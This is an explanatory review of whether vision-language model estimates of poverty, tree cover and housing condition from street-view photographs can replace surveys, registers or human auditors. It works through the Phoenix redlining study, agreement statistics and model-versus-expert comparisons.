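# Can vision-language model estimates of neighbourhood conditions from street photographs stand in for official data?

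## Neighbourhood estimates from street photographs and the official figures they are checked against

Governments describe neighbourhoods with figures such as the poverty rate, the typical house price or the share of land covered by trees. Statistical offices and city departments get these figures from surveys, censuses and registers, which are slow and expensive to maintain. Over the past few years, researchers have tried to estimate them more cheaply from street-level photographs, most of them from Google Street View. They give the photographs to a vision-language model (VLM), an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text, and ask for a number. That number, usually averaged over many photographs of one area, is an image estimate. They check its accuracy against a benchmark, which is a figure for the same area from a survey, census, register or other authoritative source.

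If estimates from street photographs agree closely enough with official figures, a city might skip the survey. But "closely enough" leaves a lot unspecified, and it helps to see first how each figure is produced.

### From photograph to figure

In a fairly typical study of the Phoenix metropolitan area, *From Pixels to Urban Policy-Intelligence*, Howell, Wu and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to estimate poverty and tree cover for 1,145 block groups (small US statistical areas, one or more of which make up a census tract). They requested Street View images facing north, east, south and west, and kept the 24,032 captured in 2023. They then removed blank and unusable images, and every block group with fewer than ten good ones. That left 19,480 images, or about 17 per block group, so the poverty estimate for a typical block group is based on views from about four locations.

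Other projects choose their points differently. Gebru, Krause and colleagues (2017), in *Using Deep Learning and Google Street View to Estimate the Demographic Makeup*, put a point every 25 metres along the streets of 200 American cities and took images at six camera rotations from each. Liu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *CityLens*, a test of 17 VLMs on 11 indicators such as house price and life expectancy, used ten street views per area. Camera direction also matters, because a fixed compass heading can face either along the road or straight at the house fronts, depending on how the street runs. Tan (2026), in *You Cannot Photograph the Same Street Twice*, requested every location at headings of 0 and 180 degrees.

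In Phoenix, Howell and colleagues prompted GPT-4o in stages. The model first used closed lists to identify the type of housing and then signs of neglect, such as window bars, potholes, dirt lots or very old vehicles. In a later prompt, the researchers gave it those items back and asked for the share of households below the federal poverty threshold. The model had to choose one of five bands (0 to 0.20, 0.20 to 0.40 and so on) and then a value inside the band. It did all this five times per image. The researchers averaged the five answers, then averaged over the images in each block group, and finally standardised the block groups' values to a mean of zero and a standard deviation (SD) of one. Standardising removes the original units and hides a small mismatch between the prompt, which was about households, and the benchmark, which counts residents.

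Liu and colleagues compared three ways of using a VLM to estimate a neighbourhood indicator. In the direct version, the VLM estimates the indicator itself, such as the percentage of people who commute by public transport. In the normalised version, it places the area on a scale from 0.0 to 9.9. In the third version, the VLM scores each photograph on 13 visual features, such as greenery and façades, and an ordinary regression estimates the indicator from those scores. The researchers fit the regression on areas where they already know the true value, so only this version needs benchmark data before it can produce an estimate.

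The model version behind a result also matters, because most published tests used models well behind those of late 2026. The Phoenix results come from GPT-4o, and Tan's repeat-photography study mostly used gemini-2.5-flash. *CityLens* tested models of the Gemma 3 and GPT-4.1-mini generation. *Generalist vs. Specialist Vision Models for Building Attributes* (Noorani and Saldaña Ochoa, 2026) tested newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but studied floors, walls and roofs rather than poverty.

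### What the estimates are checked against

For poverty and income in the United States, the benchmark is nearly always the American Community Survey (ACS), the Census Bureau's continuous household survey. Gebru and colleagues put its cost in 2017 at about $250 million a year. It provides single-year figures only for places of 65,000 people or more, and its figures for small areas pool five years of responses. The Phoenix study therefore compared photographs from 2023 with survey responses dating back to 2019. Because the ACS surveys only a sample of households, its small-area figures also carry sampling error.

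A census tries to count every household, typically once a decade. This nearly eliminates sampling error, but the figures become more out of date between counts. A census also covers only the topics on its form, and the US census no longer includes income. Deprivation indices combine several measures. England's Index of Multiple Deprivation, for example, combines indicators of income, employment, health, crime and other matters into one weighted score and ranks small areas by it. An area can be ranked the 500th most deprived in the country, but the score has no natural unit for measuring how far off an estimate is.

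Registers list things rather than people. *Seeing the City or Recognizing the Place?* (Tan, 2026) compared what VLMs could identify in photographs of street corners with the Seattle transport department's register of curb ramps. Counties record the floors and roofing of each house for tax purposes. The main problem with these records is that they describe the building now, while the photograph may be years old, so a model that correctly identifies an old roof can be marked wrong if the roof has since been replaced. Noorani and Saldaña Ochoa checked 154 roof-material records from Gainesville, Florida, against photo dates and building permits. They found that 139 records passed for Google's images but only 74 for older crowd-sourced images of the same houses, mostly because the owner had since taken out a permit for a new roof.

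Some of the benchmarks come from companies rather than governments. The tree-cover figures for Phoenix came from Google's Environmental Insights Explorer. The US house prices in *CityLens* came from the property company Zillow and were reported by ZIP code, so, as Tan points out, every census tract within a ZIP code received the same price. Simple counts can also differ between sources. *Optimising measurement of health-related characteristics of the built environment* compared foot audits, Street View audits and routine data for 820 small areas in Britain, and two of those sources gave averages of 7 and 10 bus stops per area.

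The remaining kind of benchmark is human judgement. In *Leveraging Multimodal LLMs for Built Environment and Housing Attribute Assessment*, Yao, Ghorbany and colleagues (2026) had seven people rate the housing condition in 1,281 Street View images of buildings from 1 (uninhabitable) to 5 (excellent), and took the mean rating as the truth. The ratings were not based on any register of façade condition. Human judgement is still a good target if a city wants to spend less on inspectors.

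### From observers in a car to a prompt

The method began with human observers. In 1995 a team drove a sport utility vehicle at five miles per hour down every street in 196 Chicago census tracts, with a video recorder and a trained observer on each side. *Systematic Social Observation of Public Spaces* (Sampson and Raudenbush, 1999) reports that the team produced logs for 23,816 face blocks (one side of a street between two crossings) and coded 126 variables from the tapes of 15,141 of them. When new coders repeated a random tenth of the coding, they agreed with the original coders more than 98% of the time. Some of that agreement reflects how rare certain items were. Drug selling was recorded on only 12 of the coded face blocks, so a second coder who always wrote "no" for that item would have agreed with the first almost every time.

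Raudenbush and Sampson (1999), in *'Ecometrics'*, set out statistical methods for turning such observations into a measure of a neighbourhood. They showed that the measure's reliability depends on the number of observations used. Averaging image scores over an area follows the same logic.

Street View then let researchers audit streets without driving through them. In 2011, Andrew Rundle's group compared on-screen audits with audits done on foot. According to Tan's summary, they found weaker agreement for small features and for things that change within a week, such as litter. Health researchers still use on-screen audits. For *Neighborhood Physical Disinvestment and Incident Diabetes*, auditors answered 53 questions at each of about 1,000 Street View locations per city.

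Machine learning replaced the human auditor. Gebru and colleagues trained a classifier to sort the cars in 50 million images into 2,657 types, then fitted regressions to predict a place's census figures from its mix of cars. They fitted these on counties whose names start with A, B or C and tested them on the rest. Across 165 test cities, estimated median household income correlated with the ACS figure at r = 0.82. A companion paper, *Fine-Grained Car Detection for Visual Census Estimation* (2017), had already raised the prospect of "augmenting or supplanting" survey-based collection. But Rundle, Bader and Mooney (2022) note in *Machine Learning Approaches for Measuring Neighborhood Environments in Epidemiologic Studies* that, as of January 2022, Google's terms forbade software that extracts information from Street View images, with no exemption for academic projects. An official series would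 need a firmer legal basis for using such images.

Classifiers need many labelled examples. *Automatic Estimation for Visual Quality Changes of Street Space* (2023) proposed using multimodal models to avoid this requirement. In *Towards General Urban Monitoring with Vision-Language Models* (late 2025), Torneiro, Monteiro and colleagues reviewed 32 studies that applied VLMs or related methods to urban images with little or no task-specific training.

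Gebru and colleagues trained their regression on real ACS incomes, so it produced estimates in dollars on roughly the right scale. A VLM that is simply prompted for a number such as 0.35 has not been fitted to official figures in this way, so it may reliably identify the poorer of two streets but still misjudge how poor each one is.

### Agreement in ranks and agreement in levels

Take four invented areas, with a benchmark poverty rate and an image estimate for each.

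| Area | Benchmark | Image estimate | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 30% | +20 |
| B | 20% | 35% | +15 |
| C | 30% | 40% | +10 |
| D | 40% | 45% | +5 |

The estimates are in the correct order, so Spearman's rank correlation, which measures only order and which Yao and colleagues use for their housing ratings, equals 1. But every estimate is too high. The mean absolute error (MAE), the average size of the errors ignoring their sign, is 12.5 percentage points. The bias, the average error with its sign kept, is the same because all the errors are positive.

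R² is the share of variation in the benchmark that an estimate accounts for, and researchers compute it in two ways that give wildly different answers here. One way is to fit a straight line from estimate to benchmark first. In the example the line is

benchmark = 2 × estimate − 50,

it passes through all four points, and R² is 1. The other way takes the estimates as they stand:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared gaps) / (sum of squared deviations of the benchmark from its mean).

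The squared gaps add up to 400 + 225 + 100 + 25 = 750. The benchmark's squared deviations from its mean of 25 add up to 225 + 25 + 25 + 225 = 500. So R² is 1 − 750/500 = −0.5. A negative R² means the estimates are less accurate than using the benchmark's mean for every area.

Howell and colleagues report an R² of 0.60 for poverty, but this comes from a regression, so errors in the level of the estimates cannot lower it. When Liu and colleagues had VLMs answer directly or on the normalised scale, most of the R² values were low or negative. The difference between these results partly reflects different models and cities, and partly different definitions of R².

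A standardised effect is a difference between groups expressed in SDs of the outcome. Suppose an old policy affected C and D but not A and B. In the benchmark, poverty is 20 points higher in the affected areas (35% against 15%) and the SD is 11.2 points, so the effect is 1.79. In the image estimates, the difference is only 10 points, but the SD is also half as large, so the effect is again 1.79. The standardised effects therefore don't show that the image estimates shrink the real gap by half.

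An estimate is valid if it measures what it is meant to measure, and reliable if repeating the measurement gives the same value. If someone photographed the four areas again and the VLM returned 30, 35, 40 and 45 once more, the estimates would be fully reliable but no closer to the true values. Averaging over more photographs reduces random scatter but not a bias that all the photographs share.

### What "standing in" can mean

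Whether the invented estimates could stand in for the benchmark depends on what they are used for. They would be good enough for a city that wants to plant trees in its poorest areas first, because the city only needs to know how the areas rank.

Using an image estimate as the outcome in a policy study is more demanding. The Phoenix team did this for redlining, the 1930s practice of marking certain neighbourhoods, often those of minorities, as hazardous for mortgage lending. Such a study has to measure the difference between groups correctly, so the errors must not depend on which group an area belongs to. If a VLM overrates poverty particularly where houses are old, and redlined areas have old houses, part of the estimated effect of redlining is due to the model's error. Showing that two sources give the same effect also requires an equivalence test, which checks whether the effects differ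 by less than a margin stated in advance. And since nearby areas tend to resemble each other (spatial dependence), 1,145 block groups provide less evidence than 1,145 independent observations would.

Good agreement between the estimates and official figures across areas in a single year does not show that the estimates can track change. If the line from the example held over time, a ten-point fall in poverty would move the estimate by five points, and an unrelated five-point shift between one visit of the camera car and the next could hide it completely.

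Another use is publishing a level for one area, which is what people usually mean by official statistics. Suppose a grant goes to areas with more than 25% poverty. Only C and D qualify under the benchmark, but all four areas qualify under the image estimates. A published level needs a small error in that particular area and an honest statement of how large the error might be, and a correlation across a city, however high, provides neither.

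The literature supports four positions on how far image estimates can replace official data. Howell and colleagues hold that they can already replace survey figures for evaluating a policy. A narrower view is that models can replace field observers for what is visible from the road, but cannot replace household surveys. This view draws on work like that of Yao and colleagues and on *Generative Multimodal Models for Social Science* (2025), in which GPT-4o picked out built-environment features in 1,101 satellite and street images. Tan's comparison with existing urban data supports a more sceptical position, that for many attributes a photograph adds little to what a city can already get from its registers or from known values nearby. The fourth position is to keep a survey sample and combine it with image estimates, which fits Gebru and colleagues' view of their method as a complement to surveys.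 Tools such as prediction-powered inference can do this by using a small sample of true values to correct a model's predictions and give valid confidence intervals.

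## The case that image estimates can replace survey figures in policy evaluation

Policy evaluations usually compare the neighbourhoods a policy affected with those it didn't, and rarely need the poverty rate of one particular neighbourhood. Howell and colleagues therefore argue that if a VLM's estimates from photographs show the same gap between the two groups as official figures do, an analyst can use them for the evaluation, even if the estimates for many single neighbourhoods are wrong. They tested this on redlining in Phoenix, found a close match on poverty, and concluded that VLMs are "policy-grade instruments for neighborhood measurement".

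Checking whether image estimates reproduce a policy effect found in survey figures is in one way a better test than correlating the two across a city, because it can expose errors concentrated in the areas the policy covered. It also fits the view of Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in urban science and practice*, that the value of these tools depends less on technical novelty than on whether researchers can evaluate them.

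### Redlining and the comparison groups

According to *Estimating the causal effect of redlining on present-day air pollution*, a US federal agency told the Home Owners' Loan Corporation (HOLC) in 1935 to draw maps grading residential areas by how safe they seemed for investment, and these grades directly influenced lending. The grades ran from A to D, and the D areas, coloured red on the maps, were home to Black residents, immigrants and other minorities. *Beyond redlining* reports that HOLC graded areas in 239 cities, and that lenders and the federal housing authority systematically denied loans and insurance to people in C and D areas. Families there had less chance to own a home and build wealth.

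*Historically Redlined Neighborhoods Are More Likely to Lack Green Space Today*, from Columbia University Mailman School of Public Health, describes one lasting trace of redlining. In *Association of Neighborhood Racial and Ethnic Composition and Historical Redlining*, Yang, Cho and colleagues (2023) used street images and found fewer dilapidated buildings and more green space in predominantly White neighbourhoods. Howell and colleagues therefore knew roughly what to expect in redlined areas, namely more poverty and fewer trees. If the image estimates had shown no gap, the most likely explanation would have been that the estimates were wrong.

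Phoenix has few graded areas, however. The sample of 1,145 block groups contains 27 redlined ones, 49 with a B or C grade, and a single one with an A. To get enough cases, the researchers added ungraded block groups that resembled the graded ones:

- The "ideal" group has 150 block groups: the one with an A grade and 149 affluent ones in Gilbert, a nearby suburb.
- The "stable/declining" group has 968: the 49 with a B or C grade and 919 ungraded ones in Phoenix.

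They expected a smaller redlining effect against the second group than against the first, and used this prediction to check that the results weren't an artefact.

Researchers estimating the effects of redlining usually compare areas just on either side of a redlining boundary, as *Estimating the causal effect of redlining on present-day air pollution* describes. Comparing central Phoenix with Gilbert is not a strong design for this purpose, because the two places differ in many ways unrelated to the 1930s maps. But the same confounding affects the result whether the poverty figures come from the ACS or from photographs, so the two results can still be compared.

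The bigger worry is that the test is easy. Benchmark poverty averages 62% in the redlined block groups and 13% in the ideal ones, a gap that a fairly crude measure could detect. The comparison with the rest of Phoenix, where benchmark poverty averages 34%, is harder.

### From visible cues to a share

Howell and colleagues told GPT-4o to act as an "urban auditor" and not to infer anything about identifiable people. For poverty, GPT-4o could answer exactly zero only if it had found no sign of neglect. The researchers used the same kind of staged prompts for canopy. While listing the signs of neglect in a photograph, GPT-4o also noted whether trees, palms or large shrubs were present. The researchers later gave it those items back and asked for the share of the visible area under overhead canopy, in the same five bands and excluding grass and small bushes.

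The canopy prompt has the model estimate tree cover as a share of the photograph, while the benchmark is a share of land. A large tree close to the camera can fill half the frame while covering very little ground, so there is no reason to expect the two levels to match.

For comparison, the researchers also ran an older method on the same streets. They used a ResNet, a type of image-recognition network, trained on a public dataset of labelled scenes. It performs segmentation, assigning every pixel to a category such as road, building or tree, and the team estimated poverty and tree canopy from each category's share of the pixels. Extracting features from street images in bulk was already well established. *Urban visual intelligence* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) had related street-view features to many aspects of urban life using about 27 million panoramas from seven US metropolitan areas.

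### The regression, with and without neighbours

For each source of data, Howell and colleagues fitted versions of one regression:

outcome = δ × redlined + controls + ZIP-code effects + ρ × (outcome in adjoining block groups) + error

The outcome is poverty or tree canopy, measured in standard deviations. "Redlined" is 1 for a redlined block group and 0 otherwise, so δ is the redlining effect. The first version of the model has only that term. The second adds controls from the American Community Survey: population density, the dependency rate, linguistic isolation, and the Black, Hispanic, Asian and college-educated shares of the population. The third also gives each ZIP code its own baseline, so δ comes from comparisons within a ZIP code. The fourth replaces those baselines with a spatial lag, the ρ term, to allow for spatial dependence.

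The effects on poverty, in SDs, were:

| Compared with | Version | ACS | GPT-4o | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | No controls | 2.05 | 2.16 | 1.38 |
| Ideal | Controls | 1.09 | 1.21 | 0.53 |
| Ideal | Controls and ZIP codes | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.59 |
| Ideal | Controls and spatial lag | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.21 |
| Stable/declining | No controls | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Stable/declining | Controls | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.03 |
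| Stable/declining | Controls and ZIP codes | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Stable/declining | Controls and spatial lag | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.01 |

In the three versions without the spatial lag, GPT-4o's result is within about 0.12 SD of the ACS result in both the easy comparison and the harder one. Segmentation nearly always falls well short of the ACS result. The effect is smaller against the stable/declining group, as the team predicted.

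The spatial-lag rows look worse, with GPT-4o's effect about twice the ACS effect or more, but the total effects may still be similar. In a spatial-lag model, δ is only the first round of the effect, because higher poverty in one block group raises the predicted poverty of its neighbours, which feeds back. If the lag is an average over neighbours, the total effect is about δ/(1 − ρ). For example, with invented values of ρ, a δ of 0.35 and a ρ of 0.6 give a total effect of 0.88, while a δ of 0.68 and a ρ of 0.2 give 0.85. The δs alone can't show whether the total effects were this close in Phoenix.

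### Putting the sources into one regression

Howell and colleagues stacked the data from all three sources into one regression to test directly whether the redlining effect differs between them, which separate regressions don't do. Each block group appears three times, once with its official value, once with GPT-4o's estimate and once with the segmentation estimate. The regression estimates the redlining effect in the official data and how much that effect changes under each of the other two methods. If the change for GPT-4o is zero, its estimates give the same redlining effect as the official data.

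To measure the uncertainty, they used a bootstrap. They drew block groups at random with replacement, always keeping a block group's three rows together, refitted the regression, and repeated this 500 times. The middle 95% of the 500 results is the confidence interval. (Drawing block groups one by one treats them as independent, which neighbouring areas aren't.)

For poverty, the average effects were:

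| Source | Effect (SD) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| ACS | 0.64 | 0.56 to 0.72 |
| GPT-4o | 0.58 | 0.50 to 0.64 |
| Segmentation | 0.23 | 0.09 to 0.35 |

An analyst with only the photographs and GPT-4o would have found about nine tenths of the effect that the ACS shows, compared with a bit over a third using pixel counts. This is the core of the Phoenix case, and on poverty I think the GPT-4o result is fairly impressive for a model that had no training on Phoenix incomes. The researchers could not reject the hypothesis that the effect estimated with GPT-4o equals the official one. They concluded that GPT-4o replicates the benchmark, but such a test can't support a conclusion that strong.

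The results for canopy are less consistent. In Howell and colleagues' illustrative stacked regression with ZIP-code baselines, the official canopy effect is −0.83 SD and GPT-4o's is 0.35 SD closer to zero, a statistically significant difference. This conflicts with their statement that they could not reject equality for GPT-4o on any outcome. In the spatial-lag version, the official effect is −0.33 and GPT-4o's difference is +0.36, so the canopy gap disappears in GPT-4o's estimates. Segmentation matches the official canopy effect almost exactly in both versions. In the separate regressions with ZIP-code baselines and the ideal comparison group, GPT-4o instead gives a larger canopy gap than the benchmark, −0.75 against −0.54. The claim that image estimates reproduce the policy effect therefore rests mainly on the poverty results.

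### Why reading the scene might beat counting pixels

Across all 1,145 block groups, GPT-4o's estimates also fit the benchmarks much better than the segmentation estimates do. These are the R² values:

| Predictors | Poverty | Canopy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Segmentation | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Demographics from the ACS | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4o and demographics | 0.69 | 0.56 |

Howell and colleagues attribute the advantage to what they call holistic scene reasoning. A wrecked car and a new one can fill the same number of pixels, and a segmentation network that labels both as "car" does not distinguish between them. A VLM can detect that the car has no wheels, the lot behind it is bare dirt and the windows have bars, and combine these details in one assessment.

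Their best evidence comes from a poverty regression that includes both GPT-4o's estimate and the segmentation estimate. R² stays at 0.60, and the coefficient on the segmentation estimate drops from 1.08 to 0.06, which is indistinguishable from zero. GPT-4o's estimate therefore already contains the information about poverty in the pixel shares. For canopy, segmentation still adds a little information.

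This shows that GPT-4o extracted more from the images, but not that it did so by reasoning about the whole scene. The researchers gave GPT-4o a list of cues chosen because they go with poverty, while the segmentation network came with general-purpose categories. Cues such as window bars and dirt lots might account for most of the improvement even if a simple regression combined them. One could test this by fitting such a regression to GPT-4o's own cue counts and comparing its accuracy with that of the model's final poverty estimates. If the regression did as well, the improvement would come from recognising the cues, and the final reasoning step would be unnecessary.

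Seven ordinary demographic variables from the ACS predict poverty almost as well as the photographs do, so a city that has them already has much of the information GPT-4o can offer. But adding GPT-4o's estimates to those variables raises R² from 0.56 to 0.69, so the images contain some information that the variables don't.

The fit also varies along the range. The team ran quantile regressions, which model chosen percentiles of the benchmark instead of its average, and measured each fit with a pseudo-R². For poverty, GPT-4o's value is 0.36 at the 10th percentile and 0.52 at the 75th. For canopy, it rises from 0.17 at the 10th percentile to 0.32 at the 90th. The canopy estimates are therefore least informative at the low end, which matters most to a city that wants to plant trees.

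### A gap between groups and a value for one neighbourhood

In the original units, GPT-4o's poverty estimates are far below the benchmark. They average 4% in the ideal group, 11% in the stable/declining group and 20% in the redlined group, compared with 13%, 34% and 62% in the benchmark. The gap between redlined and ideal areas is 16 percentage points in GPT-4o's estimates and 48 in the benchmark. The standardised effects still match because GPT-4o's estimates are also much less spread out.

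Some of this gap in levels may come from different definitions of poverty in the prompt and the benchmark, rather than from errors by GPT-4o. The federal poverty rate for the city of Phoenix is around 15%, so an average of 34% for ordinary Phoenix neighbourhoods suggests that the benchmark variable includes people somewhat above the poverty line.

Rescaling the estimates to fit the benchmark would correct the average level, but not the errors for individual block groups. The group averages and spreads imply a standard deviation of about 22 points for benchmark poverty across the sample. An R² of 0.60 leaves 40% of the variance unexplained, so even after the best linear correction, the typical error for a block group is about 22 × √0.4, or 14 points, part of which is sampling error in the ACS. An error of that size is far too large for deciding whether one neighbourhood qualifies for a grant.

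Estimates that are too inaccurate to use for a single address can still be accurate enough to compare groups, which is all the evaluation needs. If the errors are independent and unrelated to redlining, they mostly cancel, and the average over 27 block groups is off by only about 14/√27, or 2.7 points, compared with a gap of 48 points.

GPT-4o's estimates probably understate how much the redlined neighbourhoods differ from one another, even allowing for survey noise. Within this group, the estimates have an SD of 4 points, or about 9 after rescaling, while the benchmark's SD is 23. An analyst could use the estimates to show that redlined areas are poorer on average, but not to identify which of the 27 most needs help.

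The close match in effects is also slightly odd, given an R² of 0.60. If GPT-4o's estimates were a rescaled copy of the benchmark plus noise unrelated to redlining, the noise would widen their spread, and dividing by that wider spread would shrink the standardised effect. Specifically, it would multiply the standardised effect by the correlation between the two series, which is √0.60, or 0.77. The ACS effect without controls was 2.05, so the GPT-4o effect should have been about 1.6, but it was 2.16.

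There are two possible explanations for that result. GPT-4o may overrate poverty in redlined areas relative to ideal ones, perhaps because it reacts to old buildings, and this bias happens to offset the shrinkage. In another city the bias could be larger or smaller, and the two effects would no longer match. Or the ACS figures may be noisy enough to shrink the ACS effect by a similar amount. In that case the photographs track true poverty about as well as the survey does, which would strongly support Howell and colleagues. We can't tell from the two effects alone which explanation is correct.

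### The journal version and the untested cases

These results come from the preprint of September 2025. The team has since prepared a version for the journal *npj Urban Sustainability* under a new title. The code repository for that version, AntJam-Howell's *MLLMs, Street View and Urban Policy-Intelligence*, has the same three-way comparison and the same kinds of regression and bootstrap. It adds an analysis of the ACS margin of error by HOLC grade, which is directly relevant to the puzzle about noise. It also uses the 2018–2022 ACS release as the poverty benchmark, where the preprint used the 2023 figures. The repository describes the canopy benchmark as Tree Equity Score data but keeps the abbreviation for Google's Environmental Insights Explorer, so it's unclear whether the data changed or only the description.

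The accompanying dataset, *Multimodal LLM, Geospatial AI, and Urban Policy* (2025), went online in December 2025. Its summary says that the paper "evaluates whether" VLMs can recover redlining's effects, which is more cautious than the preprint's "policy-grade". Neither page restates the effect sizes. But GPT-4o's answers for each image are now public, so other researchers can check the canopy results or run the regression on cue counts without paying for new queries.

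It is unclear how far the result generalises, and Howell and colleagues call for validation in other policy settings. They tested one model in one metropolitan area on one policy. A newer model might do better or have different biases. Phoenix is also a desert city, where a bare dirt lot may not indicate the same conditions as it would in Boston. And redlining has had about 90 years to affect buildings and streets, whereas a rent subsidy or a tax credit could reduce poverty within two years without changing anything visible in a photograph. An evaluation based on photographs would then make the policy look like a failure.

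Even in Phoenix, the photographs replaced the survey only as the source of the outcome variable. All but the simplest versions of the regression used controls from the ACS. A city that cancelled its survey would still have GPT-4o's estimate of poverty, but it would need another source for the controls.

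## The case that models can replace field observers but not household surveys

Howell and colleagues had GPT-4o list what was visible in each photograph and then estimate a poverty rate from that list. A narrower view is that VLMs are useful only for the first step, as a cheap way to audit whatever a camera can see. On this view, researchers should check a VLM against a trained observer or a register of physical features, and a city would still have to survey households to learn about incomes.

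### The model as one more coder

*StreetLens* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool built around this idea. A researcher uploads the codebook that human coders use, along with some coded examples, and a VLM answers the same questions about the same streets. The software first separates questions about objects (is there graffiti?) from questions about perception (is the street in good, fair or poor condition?). Kim and colleagues plan to assess the model as they would a new human coder, by measuring how closely its ratings match those of other coders. They have published the workflow but no results on agreement.

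Using models is appealing mostly because it would save labour. The auditors for *Neighborhood Physical Disinvestment and Incident Diabetes* coded both the newest and the oldest image at every location in four cities, giving roughly 400,000 answers.

Jang and Kim (2024) gave an early statement of the case in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Built Environment Auditing Tools*. They found that ChatGPT and Gemini agreed strongly with DeepLabv3+, an older image-segmentation network. But models can agree because they make the same mistakes. To show that a model can replace observers, researchers have to compare it with observers, and to interpret that comparison they need to know how well observers agree with each other.

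### How well human observers agree

Yan, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Using Google Street View for virtual observations of neighborhoods and dwelling units*, took addresses from a field test of the US National Crime Victimization Survey. Before knocking on a door, the survey's interviewers had noted details such as the type of building and any signs of neglect. Two virtual observers then answered the same questions using Street View.

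On whether the dwelling showed signs of being badly kept, the two sources agreed at 85% of addresses. That sounds good until one looks at where the agreement comes from. Scaled to 1,000 addresses, the published percentages imply this table:

| | Interviewer: badly kept | Interviewer: not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual observer: badly kept | 35 | 45 | 80 |
| Virtual observer: not | 105 | 815 | 920 |
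| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

In nearly all the houses on which the interviewers and virtual observers agreed, neither saw a problem. The virtual observers flagged only 35 of the 140 houses that the interviewers flagged.

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is what we would get if each source flagged the same number of houses as before but picked them at random. Here it is 0.08 × 0.14 + 0.92 × 0.86, or 0.802. So κ = (0.850 − 0.802) / (1 − 0.802) = 0.24, on a scale where 0 is agreement no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

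These are the results for all seven items, from more than 600 addresses:

| Item | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Type of dwelling | 94% | 0.87 |
| Security measures | 84% | 0.41 |
| Neighbourhood income level | 77% | 0.39 |
| Neighbourhood safety | 73% | 0.33 |
| Dwelling not well kept | 85% | 0.24 |
| Signs of children | 82% | 0.18 |
| Neighbourhood not well kept | 84% | 0.16 |

When a condition is rare, chance agreement is high, so a few disagreements can lower kappa sharply. Yan and colleagues think this explains part of the low values. Kappa is still much more informative than the percentage alone, which would rate "neighbourhood not well kept" the same as "security measures".

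The two virtual observers also both coded a random 50 addresses, and their average kappa with each other was 0.61. They looked at the same pictures, so differences in date and viewpoint can't explain their disagreement. A VLM that reached about 0.6 against one trained virtual observer would therefore be doing roughly as well as a second one, though 50 addresses is a small sample and the average covers both easy and hard items. People can disagree even on items that sound easy. In a Taiwanese study of 74 street segments, *Validity and reliability of the virtual audit tool for estimating built-environment characteristics*, virtual and field audits agreed on 83.4% to 99.5% of answers depending on the category, but the kappa between two raters for grocery stores was only 0.43.

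Virtual observers also can't see every address. About 19% of the addresses that Yan and colleagues sampled had no Street View image, and for many others the observers couldn't confirm that they had the right building. The study had usable images for 55% of the sampled addresses. A VLM working from the same images would miss the same addresses, whereas an interviewer can walk up to the house.

### Prompted models against human raters

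The study with the newest models, by Yao and colleagues in April 2026, compared GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 with people trained in architecture. Each model labelled 143 Street View images on 12 attributes, including the condition of the house, walkability and energy efficiency. Yao and colleagues instructed the models to judge "using only visible evidence", to pick exactly one label per attribute from a list with written definitions, and to choose the most conservative plausible label if the evidence was limited. They ran each model five times per image, shuffling the order of the attributes, and took the majority label. Six experts did the same task for 25 of the images.

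To measure agreement among several raters they used Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance.

| Rater | Alpha | Correlation with experts' majority label | MAE (label steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experts, with one another | 0.64 | | |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, five runs | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.33 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, five runs | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.4, five runs | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.39 |

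The experts' alpha measures agreement among six people with different training and taste, while the alpha for a model such as Claude measures agreement among five runs of that same model. Claude was the most consistent of the three models but had the largest average error against the experts. When Yao and colleagues pooled all 15 runs from the three models, alpha was still 0.92, so adding another model is very different from adding another person, and the models may well be making the same mistakes.

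A correlation of around 0.8 with experts is good, but it probably overstates the models' accuracy because it pools all 300 combinations of image and attribute. Suppose nearly every house is "secure", the first label on the safety list, and has "limited accessibility", the third label on the accessibility list. A model that gave every house those two labels without using the images would still produce a positive correlation. The pool also includes the region of the United States, an attribute whose six labels have no natural order. Separate kappas for each attribute would be more useful to a city that only needs data on, say, roofs and siding.

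In July 2026, *AI vs Human Expert Reasoning* (Shabrina, Asa and colleagues) tested models on buildings outside rich countries, in a poor coastal district of Jakarta. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all old models by then, were asked to classify the buildings by construction material, current use and number of storeys. They had to choose from fixed categories and explain each choice in 200 words. Civil engineers and architects labelled the images for comparison, first 2,000 and then 6,000.

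On the larger set, Gemini matched the experts 71.6% of the time, GPT-4o 70.6% and Claude 69.7%. All three did best on storeys and worst on current use, where they often confused mixed-use buildings with purely residential ones. This fits the narrower view, since a family living behind a shop may not be visible from the street. The wording of the prompt also affected the results. When a single prompt asked everything at once, GPT-4o's recall for construction material (the share of each category's buildings that it correctly identified, averaged over categories) was 0.57 on the 2,000 images. It rose to 0.75 when the prompt also told the model to work step by step.

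It's hard to say whether 70% is good, though. Shabrina and colleagues report percentage agreement but not kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, and chance agreement could be high in a district of mostly low-rise housing. They also don't report how often the experts agreed with each other. The models' 70% would be close to expert agreement if two engineers agreed on a building's use 75% of the time, but well below it if they agreed 95% of the time.

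Clear definitions seem to help models label neighbourhood features. In *Generative Multimodal Models for Social Science*, Law and Roberto report that GPT-4o labelled features connected with residential segregation with "high validity" compared with experts, provided the researchers gave it well-defined labels to choose from.

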